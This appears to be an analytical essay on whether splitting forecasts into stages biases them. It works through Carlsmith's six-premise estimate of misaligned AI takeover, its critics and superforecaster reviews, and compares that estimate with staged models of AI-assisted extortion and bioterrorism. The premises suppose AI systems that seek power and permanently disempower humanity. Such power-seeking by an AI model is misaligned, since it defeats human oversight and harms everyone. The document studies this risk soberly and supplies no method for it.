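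Counting only the failed forecasts can't show whether the estimates were accurate, because it leaves out the total number of forecasts. Of 1,000 events given a 2% chance by multiplying the probabilities of their stages, about 20 should happen if the estimates are right and about 100 if the true chance is 10%. Someone who had heard of only two that happened couldn't tell which was the case. A complete record of far fewer forecasts would be enough to tell them apart. Among 100 independent events estimated this way, about two should happen if the estimates are right and about ten if the true chance is 10%.

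Kaufman thought two examples were too few and ended his reply by asking readers for other cases, whether successes or failures. But examples that readers remember would have the same bias as Yudkowsky's. A better test would randomly assign forecasters to estimate the same events either directly or by multiplying the probabilities of stages, vary the number of stages, and score the answers once the outcomes were known. It would need to include both likely and unlikely events, because a method that lowers every estimate will look accurate on a list of things that didn't happen.

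## The six-premise estimate of misaligned takeover

Enough people have put their own numbers into one product estimate of AI takeover to allow a rough version of such a test. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits misaligned takeover into six premises, each a stage with its own conditional probability. More than thirty people have since given their own probabilities for some or all of the premises, and most also gave an overall figure.

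### Carlsmith's premises and values

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith estimated the chance that advanced AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. "Advanced systems", the term used in the table, are AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people.

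| Premise, to come true by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
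| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Some of his reasons show that he updated on the earlier stages. He gave the fourth premise 65% because, if the second and third are true, people are probably building systems that are both dangerous and tempting to use. For the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far short of the loss of all human power. But he thought a world that had already allowed that much damage would be in a dire position.

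Carlsmith was unsure of the result. When he put low and high values on the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he didn't include new values for the premises, so readers can't tell which of them had changed. Raising the fifth from 40% to 80% would double the product, and treating the first two as certain would nearly double it, to 9.9%.

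### Bensinger's objection and Carlsmith's defence

In the report, Carlsmith mentions all three of the faults Yudkowsky describes and accepts that the third applies. He called the product of his six probabilities a lower bound, because takeover could happen even if some of the premises were false. For instance, people might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity when they had no strong incentive to. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

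Rob Bensinger, who later helped edit Soares's essay on ruin, responded to the report on an online forum. He thought 5% was far too low, and his first guess at the reason was the multiple-stage fallacy. He granted that he was rejecting a careful analysis because of its conclusion, without an equally detailed one of his own. He also granted that a person can reasonably be about 95% sure that a claim is false if it requires enough unlikely things. More broadly, he worried that people in this field tend to publish low numbers for AI risk because high ones sound alarmist.

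Carlsmith answered that leaving a claim unsplit can hide how much it requires. Replying to another critic in the same discussion, he gave the example of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which can be read as a chain of about five claims. Bostrom gives no probabilities for them, so readers have to guess how likely he thinks the disaster is. An experienced forecaster also defended splitting, saying that people tend to overestimate the chance of geopolitical events, and that going through what has to happen first usually brings their estimates down to a better level. However, the longest chain the forecaster could remember using had four stages, while Carlsmith's has six.

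Carlsmith asked Bensinger to name the scenarios he thought the six premises left out and say how likely they were. Carlsmith doubted that such scenarios made up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, his estimate would double from 5.1% to about 10%, which is still far below the estimates of the most pessimistic reviewers.

He also expected that people who rejected his 5% would disagree with his numbers for the premises, rather than accept those numbers and object only to multiplying them. The reviews bear this out, since the reviewers with the highest totals also gave most of the premises much higher probabilities than he did.

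In a later online discussion, one critic of the second premise complained that the 5% estimate assumed only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build AI agents. Others replied that the premise actually concerns whether there will be strong incentives to build a narrower kind of system. One of them still gave it only 90 to 95%, since some other design might be more competitive by the time such systems are feasible, while another offered to bet that companies were already spending billions on the attempt. The disagreement has little effect on the overall estimate, since raising the premise from 80% to 100% moves the product from 5.1% to 6.4%.

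### The three-premise version

Carlsmith added an appendix with a shorter list of premises to guard against the effect of a long one. Its three premises are that advanced systems become feasible (65%), that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy (35%), and that the dangerous ones then disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is 4.6%, which he rounded to 5%.

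Halving the number of premises didn't raise Carlsmith's estimate. If he had been assigning numbers near 50% whatever the question, it should have risen about eightfold. But this is a weak test, because he produced both sets of numbers and had tried to make them agree. He acknowledged this, saying he didn't think the exercise did much to prevent bias, particularly because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

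The two versions don't quite agree. The short list leaves out the premise about incentives, so it requires less than the long one and can't be less probable. If advanced systems are feasible, his six values imply that the other five premises all come true with probability 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or 7.9%. Dividing that by the 35% in the short version gives 22.6%, so he should have given the short version's last premise at least 22.6%, but he gave it 20%. He was rounding to the nearest five points, so the slip means little, but its direction is the opposite of what the multiple-stage fallacy predicts.

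The short version also has a "positive" form, framed as the chance that things will go well. Its probabilities are 35%, 65% and 80%, each 100% minus the corresponding number in the original, so its 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe is the same estimate restated. Carlsmith meant this form for readers who think it more rigorous to assign a low probability to whatever claim they are considering.

Rohin Shah, whose paper on AGI safety separates misalignment from misuse, provided a more independent check. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he had assigned his own probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then about 4% after deciding that his probability for the fourth premise was too low. This suggests that Carlsmith's values weren't peculiar to him, but Shah used the same argument, so his result can't show whether its structure lowers everyone's estimate.

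### Soares's review

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%. Their product is 77%, seventeen times Carlsmith's figure for the same list. Timelines account for a factor of 1.3 in that difference, the difficulty of building safe systems for 2.7, and the final premise for 4.8.

The last of these comes from two disagreements about the world. Soares thinks very few systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so he expects few survivable disasters. He also thinks humanity would learn nothing from one, as he believes it learned little from COVID-19. In replies published alongside the review, Carlsmith points to the strong public reactions to the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He can imagine research bans and threats to bomb large computing centres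 if a rogue AI had killed 50 million people. Soares agrees that such a disaster might have that effect, but doesn't expect one of that size.

In the last part of his review, Soares worried that Carlsmith's 5% was mostly a product of the multiple-stage format. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every stage will end up near 1/64 (1.6%) with six stages and near 1/8 (12.5%) with three. Carlsmith's figure is close to the geometric mean of the two.

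The 5% estimate is poor evidence for this. A forecaster who drifted towards 50% would get very different answers from the two lists, not 5% from both. The reviewers' answers also vary too much to be mostly a product of the format. Carlsmith collected reviews from twelve people, whose overall estimates range from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to Soares's 77% or more. The format may still have lowered each estimate somewhat.

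Soares tested the size of the effect on himself. He guessed that six premises would give him a lower answer than three, then quickly chose six probabilities, to the nearest five points. They multiplied to 69%, compared with 77% from three premises. He thought even 77% was too low, because some catastrophes don't fit the premises and his numbers for the later premises would probably rise if he thought about them longer.

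| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| Humanity disempowered | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5.1% | 30% | 69% |

Soares's estimates of 77% and 69% are a rare case of one person estimating nearly the same event at two levels of granularity. The fall is in the direction Yudkowsky described, but Soares expected it, and Carlsmith had been aiming for agreement in his own self-test, so neither test is strong evidence. Taken at face value, doubling the number of stages lowered Soares's estimate by a tenth. The gap between him and Carlsmith is proportionally more than a hundred times larger, measured by how far the lower figure would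 have to rise to reach the higher one.

Soares also argued that the later probabilities should be much closer to 100%, because the future usually surprises people. If the first two predictions on a list written in advance came true, whoever wrote it was probably right about something deeper. Carlsmith agreed, and suggested that AI progress might be very fast, that institutions might be generally incompetent, or that Yudkowsky might simply be right about most things. He also thought he may not have updated his fifth premise far enough and was considering raising its probability, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might overlap more than he had allowed.

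But he didn't think everything was linked. The difficulty of making AI safe seemed to him largely unrelated to when AI arrives or how well governments respond. He also didn't think every long list of stages was suspect. Winning the lottery and, shortly afterward, being struck by lightning while a shark eats you does require three unlikely events. He thought the skill was in choosing stages that match the real requirements and making any common cause its own stage. For Trump's nomination, that could have meant asking directly whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner, while leaving some chance that he would win even if he wasn't.

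The positive version didn't satisfy Soares, who holds that survival is what needs many things to go right. He listed three: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Someone wanting to sound moderate might give them 50%, 75% and 60%, and so put survival at 22.5%, though these weren't Soares's own numbers. Carlsmith replied that the result depends on whether survival needs all three, and that there is surely some chance of surviving if at least one is missing, a route this pessimistic estimate omits. If that chance were 30%, survival would come to about 46%.

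### Lifland's complaint about the framing

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, got 30% from the six premises and estimated 35 to 40% for existential catastrophe from AI by any route. He gave the first and last premises the same probabilities as Carlsmith did. The sixfold difference between their six-premise estimates comes from the other four, mainly the third and fifth.

Lifland objected that the report estimates how likely people are to avoid a disaster, when it should estimate how likely they are to reach a position of safety. Board-game players often think in terms of "win conditions", positions from which they can expect to win. For AI, one such position might be a world in which the major developers have agreed to slow down and are using trustworthy systems to catch dangerous ones. Lifland thought readers of Carlsmith's premises would picture one system, or a few,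 trying to take over, and forget that safety has to hold against every developer who might build another. They would therefore hesitate to give the very high probabilities that this requirement might justify.

The premises allow for many developers, since the fourth refers to "some" deployed systems and the fifth to their combined effect. But people may not think of everything the wording covers, as the physicians who judged "none of the above" showed. If ten developers each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 65%, but someone who pictured a single typical developer would estimate 10%.

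Carlsmith replied that the chance of reaching a near-ideal future is too broad a question because it would include people misusing AI systems that work as intended, merely mediocre futures, and dangers unrelated to AI. He accepted that the report could have said more about the need for a world in which nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity. Lifland answered that this was the part he cared about, since even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes needs to know which situations are stable enough to prevent them.

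Carlsmith's report explicitly leaves out scenarios in which AI gives the wrong people power, so its 5% estimate covers misalignment alone. An estimate based on win conditions would count both misuse and misalignment, because a safe position has to be safe from both. One anonymous reviewer objected to separating the two risks on the grounds that catastrophes from misuse and from misalignment are correlated.

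### The superforecasters' answers

Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for superforecasters to review the report. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, worked through the premises separately in September 2022. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in, and gave their final answers in May 2023.

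| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters working alone (median) | Superforecasters in May 2023 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced systems are feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity disempowered | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
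| Product of the numbers above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall figure given | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The final group and Carlsmith nearly agree through the fourth premise. Their numbers imply a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from power-seeking AI, and his imply 14%. Almost all of the disagreement is about whether such a disaster would end in existential catastrophe. His numbers imply a 38% chance that it would, and the group's medians imply 2%. Part of that gap is about values, because the last premise is that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and Carlsmith saw little reason to defer to forecasters about ethics. If his 95% for that premise replaced the group's 40%, the product of the group's medians would be 0.5%.

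The 0.2% is a product of medians, which can differ greatly from the median of the forecasters' own products. Suppose three people estimate two stages. One says 90% and 20%, another says 20% and 90%, and the third says 20% for both. The median for each stage is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%. The three people's own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. So even if the group's 1% is treated as a direct estimate, comparing it with the 0.2% doesn't show that splitting made the risk look five times too small.

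The error went the other way in the first round, when the superforecasters worked alone. Their medians multiplied to 0.9%, three times the median overall figure of 0.3%. The comparison provides little evidence about the multiple-stage fallacy, because it points to opposite conclusions in two rounds of the same study.

In its survey, Good Judgment explained the concern that several premises might push estimates down, then asked respondents whether the product of their numbers differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. The wording made this a leading question. The individual numbers are more useful. Of the 17 superforecasters who gave six usable probabilities and a definite overall figure, 13 gave an overall figure that matches the product, allowing for rounding. Three gave a higher figure and one gave a lower one.

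The matches don't show that direct estimates would have been the same, since many of these people may have just multiplied their numbers. The largest mismatches look more like confusion than a mild bias. One forecaster's numbers multiply to 0.4%, but their overall figure was 15%. This person gave the last premise 10%, and the chance that all six premises are true can't be higher than the conditional probability of any one of them. Either the 15% included other routes to catastrophe or the answers were inconsistent. Another forecaster's numbers multiply to 0.007%, but their overall figure was 5%. The forecaster whose overall figure was lower than the product gave 12%, compared with a product of 16%.

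Nine of the earlier reviewers gave a number for every premise, and only Daniel Kokotajlo's overall figure clearly differed from the product. His premises multiply to 44%, but he put the risk at 65%. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, so he may have raised his overall figure to correct for it. The 65% may also include catastrophes that don't fit the premises.

A separate question gave a much higher figure. Assuming that AGI exists by 2070, the May 2023 group put the chance that loss of control over it leads to extinction, or drastically curtails humanity's potential, at 6% by 2200. That looks like a direct estimate six times as high as the 1%, but the two questions differ in several ways:

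- The 6% assumes that AGI has arrived, whereas the 1% includes the chance that advanced systems are never built. Dividing 1% by the group's 80% for the first premise gives about 1.3%.
- AGI is a more demanding condition than Carlsmith's advanced systems. The group gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070, half its figure for advanced systems.
- The 6% covers 130 more years.
- It doesn't require strong incentives, a trillion dollars of damage or any of the other intermediate premises.

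The extra years alone could explain much of the gap. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that sceptics and people concerned about AI differed by about 20 percentage points on the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100. When asked about a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Some people who give low probabilities for this century evidently expect the danger to come later.

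### How far to trust the superforecasters

The results moved Carlsmith only somewhat towards lower numbers. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would rate the risk lower than he did. He was also unsure how well a track record on short-term questions predicts accuracy on forecasts for 2070.

Faster AI progress than the superforecasters expected would most directly raise the probability of the first premise, which they had already put at 80%. Raising it to 100% would increase their product only from 0.21% to 0.26%, while the same change would increase Carlsmith's from 5.1% to 7.9%. Their 5% for disempowerment lowers the product far more. But people who underestimate AI's capabilities may also underestimate what it could do to its opponents, and so set the probability of the disempowerment premise too low.

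The speed of AI progress could affect the later premises too. Soares told Carlsmith that he would be much more hopeful if AGI came after 2070, because there would be more time to prepare. If Soares is right, faster progress than the superforecasters expected should raise their estimates for the third, fourth and fifth premises as well as the first. If the difficulty of alignment has little to do with timing, as Carlsmith thought, the effect would be smaller.

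### Undoing the hedging

The hedging model assumes that people multiply their log-odds by a factor λ below 1. If λ was 0.7, dividing the log-odds of each published probability by 0.7 recovers what the forecaster would have said without hedging. Carlsmith's 65% becomes 71%, his 80% becomes 88% and his 95% becomes 98.5%, while his two 40% estimates fall to 36%.

| Estimate | Product as given | Product with the hedging undone |
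|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' medians, May 2023 | 0.21% | 0.05% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| Lifland | 30% | 47% |
| Soares, six premises | 69% | 86% |
| Soares, three premises | 77% | 90% |

The changes almost cancel in Carlsmith's estimate. This is also true with heavier hedging, since the corrected product is 5.3% when λ = 0.5. The superforecasters' product falls by more than three quarters because they gave three of the premises less than 50%, including one at only 5%. So we can't conclude from hedging alone that either estimate is too low.

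The correction raises the pessimists' estimates substantially. Every number Lifland and Soares gave was above 50%, so undoing the hedging raises all of them except the two that Soares had already put at 100%. If everyone hedged equally, their real disagreement would be wider than it appears in the published figures.

Someone who thinks Carlsmith's 5.1% is too low therefore has to dispute particular probabilities, and the two he sets at 40% can be raised the most. Using Lifland's 75% and 80% for those two and keeping the other four gives 19%. Whether the higher figures are justified depends on how hard it is to make AI systems safe and whether people could recover from a trillion-dollar disaster.

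## Whether published models split misalignment more finely than misuse

Uneven splitting can distort a comparison of the two risks, but a small count of published models doesn't show that analysts split misalignment more finely than misuse. The longest chain in the count has nine stages and describes a computer crime, which is a form of misuse. It is natural to suspect that misalignment gets the longer lists, because the best-known list of stages for either risk, Carlsmith's six premises, is about misalignment.

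### A rule for counting

Analysts describe the length of their models in different ways, so here a stage counts only if the analyst gives it a probability below 100% and multiplies that probability into the result. Quantities such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack don't count, because they can be greater than 1 and so may not lower the product.

The rule changes the stage counts a lot. Soares listed about fifteen things that have to go right for humanity to survive, but he didn't multiply their probabilities, so his list has no stages under this rule. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) splits an AI-assisted computer attack on a large corporation into six steps, but only three are probabilities. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses six parameters to estimate the yearly deaths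 from epidemics that individuals or very small groups start on purpose. Two of these, the number of people who might be able to do this and the number of deaths if they succeed, aren't probabilities, which leaves four stages.

Two further studies of misuse are at opposite extremes in how finely they split the risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of computer crime and published one model in full, which has nine stages and covers a gang that extorts money from small and medium-sized companies. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, without splitting it into stages.

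| Model | Risk | Stages | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, full list | Misalignment | 6 | Existential catastrophe | 5.1% by 2070 |
| Carlsmith, short list | Misalignment | 3 | Existential catastrophe | 4.6% by 2070 |
| *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* | Misuse | 3 | Successful attack on a large corporation | Per attempt |
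| Murray and colleagues | Misuse | 9 | Successful attack on a smaller company | 6.4% per attempt |
| Righetti | Misuse | 4 | Epidemic started by an individual or very small group | 0.15% a year |
| Williams and colleagues | Misuse | None | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% a year |

The misuse percentages are baselines that assume attackers get little or no help from AI. The two epidemic estimates rise to 1.05% and 1.5% a year if AI reaches certain skill levels.

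This set is small and hand-picked. Both misalignment rows come from one author, and there are no reports by AI developers on the risks of their own systems. The set can show that analysts don't always split misalignment more finely than misuse, but not how often they do. A proper count would apply a rule fixed in advance to every published estimate of either risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes most work on catastrophic AI risk as qualitative, so even that count might find few chains for misalignment.

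### Detailed models and overall estimates

The detailed models of misuse have three, four and nine stages. For misaligned AI, Carlsmith's lists have three and six stages, and the blogger Bentham's Bulldog used five. The misalignment range falls within the misuse range, and the number of stages seems to depend more on the analyst than on the risk. Some of the researchers who split computer crime into three stages in March 2025 split it into nine in December, and Carlsmith cut his own list from six stages to three while modeling the same risk.

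Jackson and colleagues held a workshop on risk modelling with 22 experts, who could not agree on how much detail a model needs. They broadly accepted that a model should trace the path from a danger to the harm it causes. Many doubted that the available data justify long causal chains and worried that extra detail gives a false sense of accuracy.

A document's purpose explains how many stages it uses better than the type of risk does. Murray and colleagues wanted to show companies which defences to strengthen first, and a single probability for the whole crime can't show that. A survey that ranks many dangers needs only one number for each, so it usually doesn't split any of them into stages.

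A reader can therefore create an uneven comparison by taking the two numbers from different kinds of document, even if neither author made a mistake. Carlsmith's 5% for misalignment comes from six stages, while the 0.3% from Williams and colleagues comes from an estimate that wasn't split. If splitting lowers estimates, comparing the two would make misalignment look too small. Comparing a survey's unsplit figure for AI with Righetti's four-stage estimate for bioterrorism would instead make bioterrorism look too small.

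Stages also differ in how much they cover. One of Carlsmith's stages covers all of humanity's response to a disaster over several decades, while one of the nine stages of extortion may last only an hour. Two models with the same number of stages can therefore differ greatly in how finely they divide events.

### A nine-stage crime

Murray and colleagues gave their nine stages probabilities of 60%, 50%, 70%, 85%, 65%, 90%, 90%, 85% and 80%, which multiply to 6.4%. They also listed two preparatory steps but set both to 100%. A gang that fails to prepare never starts an attack, so such failures already reduce the number of attempts in the model.

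They then multiplied the 6.4% by an estimated 10 gangs and 200 attempts per gang each year, which gives 128 successful attacks a year. At about $0.8 million each, these attacks cause $102 million in yearly damage. So even when each attempt has to pass through a long chain of stages, attacks can succeed every few days. Carlsmith's 5.1% is a similar number, but it is the chance that a catastrophe happens at all.

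Having many attempts doesn't remove a bias in the stage probabilities. If the true chance of success were twice as high, there would be 256 successful attacks a year instead of 128. Hedging also pushes down probabilities like these nine, none of which is below 50%. With λ = 0.7, undoing the hedging raises the product from 6.4% to 12%, whereas the same correction raised Carlsmith's estimate only from 5.1% to 5.6%. If the analysts all hedged equally, the multi-stage format lowered this misuse estimate more than it lowered Carlsmith's, the best-known misalignment estimate.

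Some evidence suggests that the bias isn't that large. Murray and colleagues compared the model with the money that ten extortion gangs are known to collect. If everyone in the business earns about as much as these gangs' members, the model implies about $600 million in ransom payments a year worldwide. The recorded total for 2024 was $813 million. With the other inputs unchanged, a success rate of 8 or 9% would match that total, while 12% would imply more than $1.1 billion.

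The check is loose because it depends on a guess that about 3,000 people do this work, and because the estimate of 200 attempts a year already drew on records of successful attacks. One way to estimate attempts is to divide the known successes by the assumed success rate. If that rate is too low, the number of attempts comes out too high, and the two errors partly cancel. Still, the world's ransom payments limit how wrong the nine stages can be together, while nothing similar limits the six premises about takeover.

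The other two faults on Yudkowsky's list can affect this model too. Murray and colleagues asked their experts for the chance of success at each stage given success at the one before, and made the answers depend on how well AI performs on tests of computer security. This captures some of the links between stages, but perhaps not all of them. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models treat their inputs as independent, even though an AI that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others. A model with nine stages has 36 pairs of stages that might be linked, while a model with six has 15.

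The model also leaves out attacks that only lock the company's files. Two of its stages concern stealing the company's data, which puts more pressure on the company to pay. A gang could skip those stages, and without them the same numbers multiply to 8.4%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the model counts only complete success and may include steps that aren't strictly necessary.

### Counting people and counting systems

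Righetti's estimate shows how much the number of potential attackers can matter. He divided them into three groups by education. For someone with a doctorate in laboratory biology, his four stages are having the skill (20%), getting past practical obstacles and the authorities (67%), trying in a given year (0.3 in a million), and causing an epidemic after a successful release (20%). Multiplying these gives each person about an eight in a billion chance of causing an epidemic each year. But he estimates that 150,000 such people have enough money, so the chance that someone in the group causes one is about 0.12% a year. The other two groups are far larger but less skilled, and they bring the total to his published 0.15%.

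The calculation requires a person to succeed at every stage, but only one person has to succeed. Carlsmith's model has no separate parameter for how many AI systems might try to take over, so a forecaster has to account for how many there are when choosing the stage probabilities. Lifland worried that people would fail to do this.

Including the number of systems separately in the model would make that mistake less likely, but it could introduce another, because copies of one AI system share the same flaws. If a thousand copies all behave well or all behave badly, multiplying the risk from one copy by a thousand would greatly overstate the chance of a disaster. Would-be terrorists are more independent of each other, though a widely reported attack could inspire others.

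Hedging also causes a different problem here than in the extortion model, because Righetti's third stage is so unlikely that hedging would raise its estimated probability. With λ = 0.7, a forecaster whose evidence supported 0.3 in a million would answer 27 in a million, making the final estimate ninety times too high. Righetti reduced the risk of this error by using records of past attacks and rates for comparable events, but he rated the evidence for this stage as weak. A four-stage estimate of misuse could therefore be too high even if a six-stage estimate of misalignment were too low.

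Finally, detailed misuse models may leave out much of the risk they appear to measure. Righetti's model excludes governments and other well-resourced groups, as well as attacks that don't involve an epidemic. The nine computer crimes cover only part of computer crime. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods give a lower bound because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. Taking Righetti's 0.15% as the yearly risk of AI misuse would therefore underestimate that risk, however carefully he chose his four probabilities.

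### The same danger split and left whole

Of the studies in the table, the two on epidemics come closest to testing the effect of splitting within misuse. The median expert consulted by Williams and colleagues gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, and Righetti's four-stage estimate was half that. The multiple-stage fallacy would be expected to make the staged estimate lower.

The comparison is weak evidence, because the two studies covered different events. Righetti included only individuals and very small groups, which should lower his figure. But he counted any epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, while the other study counted only those with more than 100,000, which should raise his figure. These differences could easily account for a factor of two in either direction.

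Righetti also asked six experts and five superforecasters to choose their own values for his parameters. An online calculator showed them the result their values implied, and they then gave an overall estimate, which could differ from that result. Several people changed the result, but the group's overall estimates stayed close to the model's. Seeing the calculated result may have influenced the overall estimates, as in Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's report, and these reviewers had also read a draft containing Righetti's own numbers.

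The uncertainty in his estimate is much larger than any plausible effect of the format. His 90% range for the yearly risk runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of 70. By comparison, lowering the probability of each of four stages by 10% would reduce the product by about a third.

The higher, AI-assisted figures may be more relevant. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a forecasting research nonprofit that ran the survey with Williams and colleagues, the median expert's estimate rises from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

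A later randomised trial pointed slightly the other way. The company Active Site tested whether access to AI helps people with laboratory work, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results. Their estimates also moved closer together after they read each other's. Such evidence can change a misuse forecast within months, whether or not anyone splits the forecast into stages.

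The time span can affect a comparison more than the number of stages. A constant risk of 0.15% a year would add up to 6.5% over 45 years, and one of 1.05% would add up to 38%. The first total is close to Carlsmith's 5.1% by 2070, but that doesn't make the two dangers equally serious. Righetti's outcome is an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, while Carlsmith's is the permanent loss of most of humanity's future. Comparing a misuse estimate with Carlsmith's requires at least one more stage, the chance that the attack grows into an existential catastrophe.

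### Estimates that leave both risks whole

Some people have estimated both dangers without splitting either into stages. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a figure for each in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates of both in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts spent several months forecasting threats to humanity. Rose Hadshar compares Ord's figures with the tournament's in an article written with the institute.

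| Forecaster and outcome | AI | Engineered pathogens | AI figure divided by pathogen figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | 3 |
| Superforecasters (median), human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 38 |
| Superforecasters (median), over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.8% | 2.7 |

AI has the higher figure in every row. The forecasters disagree about the size of each danger (Ord's figure for AI is 26 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI), but they agree on the order. An analyst who splits misalignment into stages and then finds it less likely than misuse ranks the two differently from these forecasters, and should be able to identify which stage is responsible.

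The tournament's pairs aren't perfectly matched. Its funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens could spread dangerous information, so the institute asked about those pathogens only in a survey afterwards. The AI forecasts came from months of teamwork, while the pathogen forecasts were single answers. The superforecasters who took the survey had also given lower figures for AI than superforecasters overall, with a median of 0.225% for extinction instead of 0.38%. With that figure, the ratio falls from 38 to about 22.

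The ratio also depends heavily on the outcome. Dividing the superforecasters' medians for extinction by those for the smaller catastrophe suggests that an AI catastrophe has about an 18% chance of ending in extinction, and an engineered pandemic a little over 1%. These figures are rough, since the medians may come from different people, but they suggest that the two risks differ more at the step from catastrophe to extinction than at any earlier step. The published misuse models in the count all stop before that step.

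The figure for engineered pandemics is only a partial stand-in for the risk of AI misuse. It includes the risk that people create a pandemic without AI or that a dangerous pathogen escapes from a laboratory by accident. It also omits AI misuse unrelated to disease, such as attacks on power grids or a small group using AI to seize control of a country.

The tournament's AI category is just as imprecise. Forecasters were asked whether AI would cause extinction, which doesn't exclude people using AI to cause it. Hadshar's summary of their arguments lists biological and nuclear weapons among the possible means. If a misaligned system released an engineered virus, the same event could fit both categories. Ord's category of unaligned AI is closer to misalignment as defined here, so his pair of estimates is cleaner, but it is one person's judgement.

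Both sources also predate today's AI agents and the evidence that AI can match virologists on difficult laboratory questions. Either development could have changed the ranking of the risks as well as their estimated sizes. The tournament's participants disagreed even at the time. Its AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for extinction from AI, eight times the superforecasters' median.

### Reasons for splitting one risk more finely

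The steps are better known for some kinds of misuse than for other risks, so an uneven split isn't a sign of bad faith. Investigators have studied so many computer attacks that the organisation MITRE maintains a public list of attackers' objectives in 14 categories, and Murray and colleagues built their model from it. Jackson and colleagues found no equivalent for biological and other unconventional weapons or for loss of control over AI. Anyone modelling takeover therefore has to invent the stages as well as estimate them. As a result, models of computer crime tend to have more stages than models of takeover.

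Analysts may also not need to split a risk into steps when they have records of past cases. If police know how often a type of crime succeeds, an analyst can use that rate directly, whereas a single probability for AI takeover would look like a guess.

Models of takeover also need stages for motive, which most models of crime assume. Murray and colleagues started with gangs that already exist and want money. Whether an AI would want power is one of the main points in dispute about misalignment, and Carlsmith used two premises to address it. Righetti's model is an exception among misuse models because it assigns a probability to wanting to cause an epidemic.

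Demands from sceptics may lengthen the chain further. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks examining their disagreement, but neither group moved much towards the other. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (the median probabilities were 88% in the worried group and 90% among the sceptics). They disagreed more about what would happen next, including how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond.

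The sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with several steps, and said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities in real systems would persuade them more. They assumed at the outset that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction.

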